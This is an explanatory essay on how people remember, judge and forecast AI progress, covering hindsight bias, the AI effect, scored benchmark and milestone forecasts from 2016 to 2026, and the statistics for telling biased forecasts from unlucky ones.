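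No well-known study has compared people's recorded judgements of an AI model with their later memories of those judgements, so nobody can say which of these errors is more common. Researchers could easily make this comparison by asking people to rate a new model and estimate the chance that its successor will pass certain tests, then asking them to recall both answers after the successor appears. A second group would recall their answers after the same delay but before the successor appears, which would separate the effect of knowing the outcome from ordinary forgetting.

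The evidence so far comes only from individual cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said on a podcast in 2009 that AI with superhuman abilities might plausibly be thousands of years away. After critics reminded him of this in December 2023, he admitted in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take seriously the possibility of drastic change within a decade or so. But he wrote that even with hindsight, he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened.

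He did find a fault in his reasoning. He had demanded evidence from people who said AI would change everything, but not from people who said things would stay much the same. This lesson is useful because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Someone could have pointed out the imbalance in 2009.

Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that somebody should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. His memory may well be accurate, but he now knows the idea was right, and Fischhoff's results give a reason to trust it less than the recording from 2009.

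### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

People can remember an old forecast perfectly and still change their view of what its success would have meant. The AI effect is the habit of saying that a task takes real intelligence until a machine does it, then calling it mere computation. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think* as a recurring feature of AI research. It could lower people's opinion of an old model even if their memory of its abilities has not changed.

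When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, both then at Stanford, noticed that people discussing the news tended to turn to what AI still could not do. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they drew up a list of 20 human traits. AI appeared to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and being moral. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division, as respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 traits but by much less on the shared ones.

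About 800 other people then read an article, half of them on "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who read about trees. In further experiments, Santoro and Monin tested whether readers were just giving the answers the researchers seemed to want, and whether briefly mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce the effect. The effect appeared each time. The project had 5,111 participants in total.

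Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the shared traits, but people who had just read about machines using logic did not rate logic as less essential to being human. So the experiments support only part of the usual story about the AI effect. People gave more weight to what machines lack, but no less weight to what machines can do. They were also rating what is essential to being human, and somebody can think that love matters more to being human than logic and still regard a machine that reasons well as intelligent.

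Santoro and Monin measured the ratings right after the reading and before ChatGPT was widely known. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

The study *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT's release, people discussing art on Reddit and critics writing for the website Artnet gave more importance to criteria that do not apply to AI. Many other things changed in those months, so this alone is weak evidence. But in an online experiment, people who first judged a sculpture made by AI also gave more weight to such criteria when they then judged one made by a human. The shift concerned human art, and it remains to be shown that people judge old language models by new criteria for the same reason.

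### What a solved test can teach

It can be reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, gives chess as an example. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, because the only chess players they knew were humans, who can do many other things. Then programmers built good chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else. These programs showed that chess does not require general intelligence, which nobody could have been sure of until then.

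A calculation shows why the change of mind is legitimate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chess program has general intelligence before it plays. The observer also thinks a generally intelligent program would have a 90% chance of playing well, and any other program only a 5% chance. If the program plays well, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. Now the observer learns how such programs work and raises the 5% to 80%. Given the same good play, the chance that the program is generally intelligent is now only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. The estimate fell because the observer corrected a mistaken belief about chess while keeping the same idea of general intelligence.

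An excuse can sound like this correction, since both conclude that the task never required real intelligence. But the observer in the calculation had evidence about how the programs worked. Someone who dismisses chess only because a machine can now play it has learned nothing that would justify raising the 5%.

By this standard, the essay's second example is weaker than its first. Its author thought that five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top score on the AP Biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit, required substantial reasoning. The author took GPT-4's success as a sign that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough. But the exam result alone can't show how GPT-4 arrived at its answers, so the argument needs separate evidence that it reasoned poorly, such as the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues later gave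 it for on-the-spot reasoning.

A fair critic also applies the new rule to people, or explains why it shouldn't apply to them. Monin complained to Simmons that people dismiss each advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, although humans also learn by imitation. Sometimes there is a good reason to treat AI and people differently. For example, GPT-4 lacked the long-term memory that an employer can take for granted in a human candidate.

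Changing our view of what a test measures also doesn't make an old forecast about it correct. If somebody predicted that no machine would pass the bar exam before 2040, a pass in 2023 made the prediction wrong, whatever the exam turned out to measure. The forecaster may have been too pessimistic about the date and too optimistic about what a pass would mean. The essay allows for both errors, because it predicted that human-level AI would take decades but warned that machines might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly.

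The best protection against endless excuses is to say in advance what would count as the next advance. *The AI Progress Paradox* did this to some extent. It said that the tasks models had mastered by then needed no background information and that a qualified person could do them in a few minutes, in one pass. It warned against assuming that models would soon manage large, open-ended creative work.

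Later models have gone well beyond those few minutes, as their time horizons and their results on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects show. Anyone who accepted the essay's boundary when it appeared should count these results as real progress towards general ability. They may still decide that freelance projects are a poor test of general ability, but they would need evidence for that, as chess programs provided for chess.

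### The end of history illusion

People who have lowered their opinion of GPT-3 and then of GPT-4 may still treat their opinion of the newest model as final. Psychologists have described something similar in how people see themselves. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with reports from people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life, such as ages 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group reported.

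None of this concerned AI, and the finding itself is in dispute. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Christian Jarrett objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone for ten years, so the older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers had anticipated this objection and compared their results with a survey that had measured each participant's personality twice, about ten years apart. The changes measured in that survey were about as large as the ones people reported in the study, but the survey used a different questionnaire, so the comparison is rough. The researchers also asked about facts that are harder to misremember, such as whether people had a different best friend ten years earlier.

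Jarrett also raised the subtler problem that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone who scores 5 for extraversion, for example, may be equally likely to score 3 or 7 in ten years. Their best single prediction is 5, which the researchers would record as no expected change, although the score is certain to move by 2 points. In general, the distance from the present score to the average future score can never exceed the average distance between the present and future scores. A gap between predicted and actual change can therefore appear even when people make no mistake. The researchers did ask 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without specifying a direction, and found the same pattern, but Jarrett thought this did not entirely solve the problem.

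Following the same people over time has not settled whether people underestimate how much they will change. In their survey of life satisfaction, Harris and Busseri found that 37.7% of people predicted their future change accurately, 26.4% expected too much and 35.9% too little. They concluded that most people do not underestimate change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and found that individuals' ratings moved by about 0.15 points more than they had predicted, counting rises and falls alike. The two results are compatible, since people who expected too little change were a minority but outnumbered those who expected too much. The reanalysis compares single predictions with the size of the actual movements, so the problem of direction remains. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and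 the ‘end of history illusion’*.

Not knowing which way an opinion will change is a less convincing excuse with AI models. Someone who knows that Chatbot Arena voters became harsher on nearly all frozen models has reason to expect their own opinion of today's best model to fall, even if they cannot say by how much.

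## Whether forecasters underestimated AI progress

If a forecast was recorded before the outcome, anyone can check it without relying on memory. Its signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecaster underestimated progress. Since 2016, several groups have collected such forecasts from AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. The forecasts' errors vary considerably in both size and direction.

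### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest to predict the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. Another was MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best American high school students. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90% of the MATH problems, while the best model solved about 7%. The researchers who built MATH had found that larger models did only slightly better on it, and they thought that if this trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms.

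The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The best models scored 50.3% and about 68%, roughly 38 and 11 points higher than predicted. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, found that the forecasters had given such high scores almost no chance. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, where models improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising what happens in videos and somewhat slower at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

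Part of the error came from Hypermind's website, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities and so made some of them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that, without this limit, his range for MMLU would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he thought models had only a 5% chance of beating.

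Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without such a limit and gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be below 50.3%. Models reached that score in 2022.

Luck also affected the size of the MATH error. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the forecast's deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high. It would still have been a poor forecast, since the forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. But when scores rise in jumps, whether a single forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on the exact deadline.

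In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both results were well within his range, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. He thought the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. The MATH result was within the Hypermind forecasters' range this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside it.

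The Hypermind forecasters had less excuse for their second miss on MMLU. While the contest was still open, their median forecast was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%. Their forecast for the next year's record was therefore lower than what people could probably already achieve, a mistake someone could identify without knowing the outcome.

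The contest rules also affected the errors. The researchers who set the MATH record had another method that scored about 10 points higher, but it did not count because they had trained it on data the rules excluded. Counting it might have turned Steinhardt's slight overestimate into an underestimate.

### Milestones that AI reached early or late

Benchmarks cover only abilities that somebody has already turned into a test. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers to estimate the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 more practical milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers with what AI had done by 2023. He found that AI was ahead of the median date on six milestones and behind it on six. The median date for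 the history essay, 2023, was correct.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time, Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived early and none that arrived late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and, according to three judges, reached five of the milestones at once. The researchers' median forecasts had put those five between four and ten years away.

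The surveyed researchers also predicted a future date for a milestone that AI had already reached. In 2019, an AI program beat leading poker players, which the judges accepted as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Grace kept the milestone in the 2022 survey so that the questions would match those in the earlier survey, and the median forecast for reaching it was 2027. Some researchers may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something already achieved, but that doesn't explain their answers on the five milestones that ChatGPT then reached.

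One survey had six late milestones and the other had none partly because of when Alexander graded them. A milestone can be late only after its predicted date has passed. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so Alexander could not have found any late milestones in 2023, however slow progress had been. The size of the early errors is still informative, but the count of nine early milestones and no late ones isn't evidence that forecasters erred mainly in one direction.

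A milder version of the same problem affects the 2016 survey. The six milestones that were met early all had a median forecast date of 2026. Nine more with that date were still unmet in 2023, including assembling any Lego set and writing a song good enough for the US Top 40. It was too soon then to call any of the nine late, because they are only now due.

Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and he graded two milestones differently in his two tables. He marked human-level speech transcription and building a 3D model of a scene from a video as achieved for the 2016 survey but not for the 2022 survey. If he had used the stricter grading for both surveys, the 2016 survey would have four early milestones and six late ones. The more generous grading would give the 2022 survey eleven early milestones.

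Planned Obsolescence points out that AI reached the 2016 survey's milestones in language and programming sooner than the researchers expected, but progressed more slowly than they expected in robotics and games. In 2022, the milestone researchers expected soonest was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done when Alexander wrote.

Researchers' forecasts moved in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who gave earlier dates than those in the 2016 survey for several milestones, including a best-selling novel written by AI. But the forecast for the history essay, which was exactly right in 2016, had moved later by the 2022 survey, to 2025.

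Neither of Alexander's counts includes what may be the largest error, the forecast of when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In 2016 the median forecast was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. By August 2026, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

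### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments) made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by 2025. Four of these were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that models later achieved.

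| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In all four cases, progress was faster than most participants had expected, and the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts. A low probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The four results also aren't independent, since better mathematical reasoning would help a model with both MATH and the Olympiad.

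According to Steinhardt's 2023 analysis, the superforecasters began the tournament, around July 2022, by giving only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They may not have had time to take Minerva into account. By the final stage, around October, they had raised their forecasts. One participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but even the revised forecasts were too low.

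Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

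The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them with AI but hurt them with climate technology. This may be because superforecasters distrust predictions of rapid change. Such distrust suits most technologies, but it leads to forecasts that are too slow when a technology advances quickly. This explanation also fits the Institute's finding that individual participants did no better than either a rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen.

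### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its posts on X and its newsletter, and they did not resemble the general public or the AI profession. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of these had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

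The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 is the quality of the starting code and 1 is the level human experts reached. Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks. The other two were SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software faults, and FrontierMath, whose hardest tier GPT-6 Astra later nearly completed. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the table shows the best scores after that announcement in brackets.

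| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right, except on Cybench. At the time, the figure for OSWorld was 66.3%. It was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error on that benchmark. With this correction, the respondents clearly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, overestimated it on one and were almost exactly right on two.

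Some of the success on FrontierMath came from good timing. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 forecasters answered before o3 and 275 after it. The later group could know that the best score had just risen from 2% to 24%, more than half of the total rise to 40.7%. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and untested leading models might have scored higher.

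A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, some expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because an AI that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies train their models specifically for this test and that scores rise quickly once they get past the slow early stage. These arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI found it puzzling that the top score stopped near 81%. Together, the models had solved 87% of the problems, so about a third of those the best model missed were solvable.

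The survey also covered effects outside the laboratory, where the errors were larger. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

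If the respondents had expected the same 3.4-fold growth but started from the correct figure, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. The incorrect starting figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

The respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4% in 2024. The figure reached only about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number, but a few had forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

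Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. These ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models, so they measure progress less directly than a benchmark does.

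### How the AI 2027 scenario compared with 2025

People who expect extremely fast progress can overestimate it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress that takes ten months in the scenario would take about fifteen.

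This figure depends on how one combines the predictions. The authors first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, then combined the categories, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The authors preferred the lower figure because they did not want computing power to count for almost half of the result. That reason is sensible, and they probably didn't choose the figure out of self-interest, because it makes their scenario look worse.

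The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario had predicted June.

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on whether it is judged by the published graph or by the model behind it. The graph, which is what readers saw in April 2025, contained an error, and actual progress in the 80% horizon was 0.66 times as fast as it showed. Progress was about on schedule compared with a typical run of the model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, and the model is a better guide to what the authors believed.

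The authors judged that most of the scenario's predictions for 2025 were on pace, including that many companies would use AI agents despite their unreliability. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate the lead is two months or less.

### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 have already been exceeded. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude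 Mythos. That estimate exceeded the public's median forecast before the survey had closed.

The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, implies one doubling about every seven months, which matches the rate METR had measured for the whole period since 2019. But progress had sped up by 2026. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update put the recent doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.6 hours by the end of December. The experts seem to have extended the long-run trend instead of the faster recent one.

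The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes longer tasks than METR's earlier set. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which are for 80% horizons. METR's best estimates in early 2026 were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. At that ratio, a 40-hour working week at 50% would correspond to roughly 5 hours at 80%, well above all three medians. Even without this conversion, the experts can no longer have overestimated by much, because the record is 3.1 hours and can only rise unless METR revises it.

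The same record that shows the expert panel probably underestimated progress makes the AI 2027 forecast look far too high. In a typical run, the AI 2027 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Even if the working week that Faisal mentions were an 80% horizon, it would be only a third of that.

Counting doublings can also mislead. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The panel's forecasts lie in the range where doublings are roughly comparable. Doublings came faster in that range,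 though a forecaster who knew in advance that the easier range was over might have expected them to slow down.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little because progress might have accelerated. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

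If the working week that Faisal reports is a 50% horizon, Cotra's January median was too low, but her revised guess is so far too high by even more hours. Neither error is certain. METR's task set in March had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so the plausible range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doubted whether METR could measure a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

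Cotra had also given probabilities for ten specific achievements by the end of 2026, about 80% for five of them and about 20% for the other five. She graded these predictions in August with the help of two AI models. AI had clearly achieved two of the likely ones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. Cotra had found no AI-made four-minute film with a coherent plot, though AI seemed on track to make one by the end of the year. It was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party.

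AI had not managed four of the five unlikely achievements: planning a wedding, making a festival-quality short film, writing an outstanding text game and matching a top player of the card game Slay the Spire 2. It had arguably managed the fifth, a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. The proofs were good enough, but people told Cotra that AI agents could not explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

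Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though the count alone gives weaker support. Her probabilities add up to five expected achievements over the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If these arrived evenly, about three would have come by mid-August, and three or four did. Her conclusion rests mainly on how easily AI passed the mathematical milestones. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

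### Groups, questions and periods

Knowing a lot about AI helped in some rounds but not in others. In 2021, Steinhardt expected less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he thought most machine learning researchers would have expected even less. In 2022, AI experts made better forecasts overall than superforecasters or Hypermind's paid forecasters did. *AI 2027* predicted the most progress, and mostly overestimated progress in 2025. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

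The gap between superforecasters and experts has also closed or reversed on some questions about AI progress. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The members of the two groups have changed since 2022, when superforecasters were the more sceptical group.

Forecast errors sometimes depended more on what was being forecast than on who made the forecast. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* was only slightly low on revenue. Models were already scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, so there was little room for a forecast to be too low. Most of the large underestimates were on tests where models still did badly, such as MATH at 7% and Cybench at 35%. However,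 FrontierMath scores also started low, and the median forecast for them was almost exact.

Forecasts about practical work can be wrong even when the benchmark forecast is good. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the tasks that models managed inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100. METR's horizon doesn't measure all work in a company, so these ratios don't show that anybody forecast the benchmark wrongly. They are evidence against treating a benchmark forecast as a forecast of useful work.

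Forecasts of AI revenue and public concern about AI were wrong in opposite directions in the same year, so it's hard to say whether people underestimated AI's effects in general. Revenue may be easier to connect with what models can do, while AI competes with other national problems for public concern.

Comparing periods is harder still, because the forecasters and questions also changed. The 2022 errors were large and positive, the 2025 errors were mixed and mostly smaller, and the errors in the scored 2026 forecasts lean positive again. But the tournament's forecasts were made two or three years ahead, and the AI Digest survey's only one, so the tournament left more time for surprises such as Minerva. Hypermind came closest to repeating a test, by collecting forecasts for the same two benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. The MATH forecasts became much more accurate between those rounds, but the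 MMLU forecasts did not.

There are also fewer separate errors here than a list of questions suggests, because a few models caused many of them. Minerva's result alone contradicted the Hypermind forecast, Samotsvety's forecast and the superforecasters' first answers in the tournament. ChatGPT reached five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey, and GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record that the Hypermind forecasters failed to predict. Any test of whether forecasters tend to err in one direction has to allow for this overlap.

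## How to tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one

When Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022, the Hypermind forecasters had clearly been wrong, but it was less clear whether they should have known better. Forecasters are systematically biased if someone could have predicted the direction of their errors from what was known at the time, and unlucky if nobody could have. A single miss rarely shows which, so researchers look for patterns, either across many errors or in how forecasters revise their forecasts before the outcome is known.

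### The rule on expected revisions

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities don't contradict one another. A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. If p₀ is the probability they give today and p₁ is the one they will give next year, then

E₀[p₁] = p₀,

where E₀ is the average over everything they might learn by then, weighted by how likely they now think it is.

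Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will write a best-selling novel by 2035, but thinks they are equally likely to say 20% or 50% next year. Their average expected forecast is 35%, so they should already say 35%. For 20% to be consistent with an even chance of saying 50% next year, their forecast in the other half of cases would have to average −10%, which is impossible.

The contradiction could also cost them money. If they put the chance at 20%, they would consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AI writes such a novel. If they sold a ticket for 20 cents today and bought it back next year at the price they then thought fair, they would expect to pay 35 cents and lose 15.

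Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E, it follows from

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

If seeing a piece of evidence would make a hypothesis more likely, then not seeing it must make the hypothesis less likely. Yudkowsky gives the example of witch trials that broke this rule. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving. Someone makes the same mistake if they treat an impressive new AI model as a sign that AGI is near, and a disappointing one as a sign that companies are hiding their best work.

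The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how people often try a new model such as GPT-4, find it better than the last one and become much more worried about AI. This makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. But someone who already expects the next model to be this good, and expects to be more worried when it arrives, should be more worried now.

The rule applies only to probabilities, so someone can still expect their opinion of today's models to fall without breaking it.

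### Why one run of revisions proves little

Even a coherent forecaster can revise a probability in the same direction many times in a row, so a forecast that rises year after year doesn't prove that the forecaster should have seen the rise coming. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first.

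Suppose a candidate has ten weeks left in a race and a 50% chance of getting through them without a gaffe. If the risk of a gaffe is the same every week, it is about 6.7% a week. After one quiet week, an observer should raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 53.6%, after two to 57.4%, and after nine to 93.3%. In half of all such races, the observer raises the forecast ten times in a row without making a mistake. Each week there was also a small chance of a gaffe, which would have cut the forecast to zero.

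LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Someone who thought in 2020 that larger models might soon stop improving could therefore have raised their probability of human-level AI a little with each successful model. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* disputes the common advice in such cases to notice the trend and jump straight to the end of it.

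Many runs together are much stronger evidence than one. If an observer gave each of twenty unrelated politicians in the same position a 50% chance of winning and all twenty won, either the forecasts were biased or a coincidence with a probability of about one in a million occurred.

The rule holds for the probability of success by a fixed date, but not for a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of reaching some milestone in any given year, provided it has not done so already. The chance that AI will have reached it first passes 50% after 14 years, so in 2026 their median date is 2040. If the milestone does not arrive in the next year, their median in 2027 is 2041. They will move the date later every year until AI reaches the milestone, although their view of AI has not changed.

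### Whether the average error differs from zero

Once outcomes are known, researchers can check whether the signed errors cancel out. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the average error is ē = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical distance from the average. With many forecasts, an average error more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. With only a few forecasts, the average has to be further from zero to support the same conclusion.

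Four of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey about 2025 had percentage scores. The median forecast was too high by 7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and too low by 20 points on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath. On average, scores were about 6.6 points higher than forecast. The errors have a standard deviation of 12.1, so the standard error of the average is 12.1/√4, or about 6.0. The average is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, but with four errors it would have to be about 3.2 away to be evidence of bias at the usual 5% significance level.

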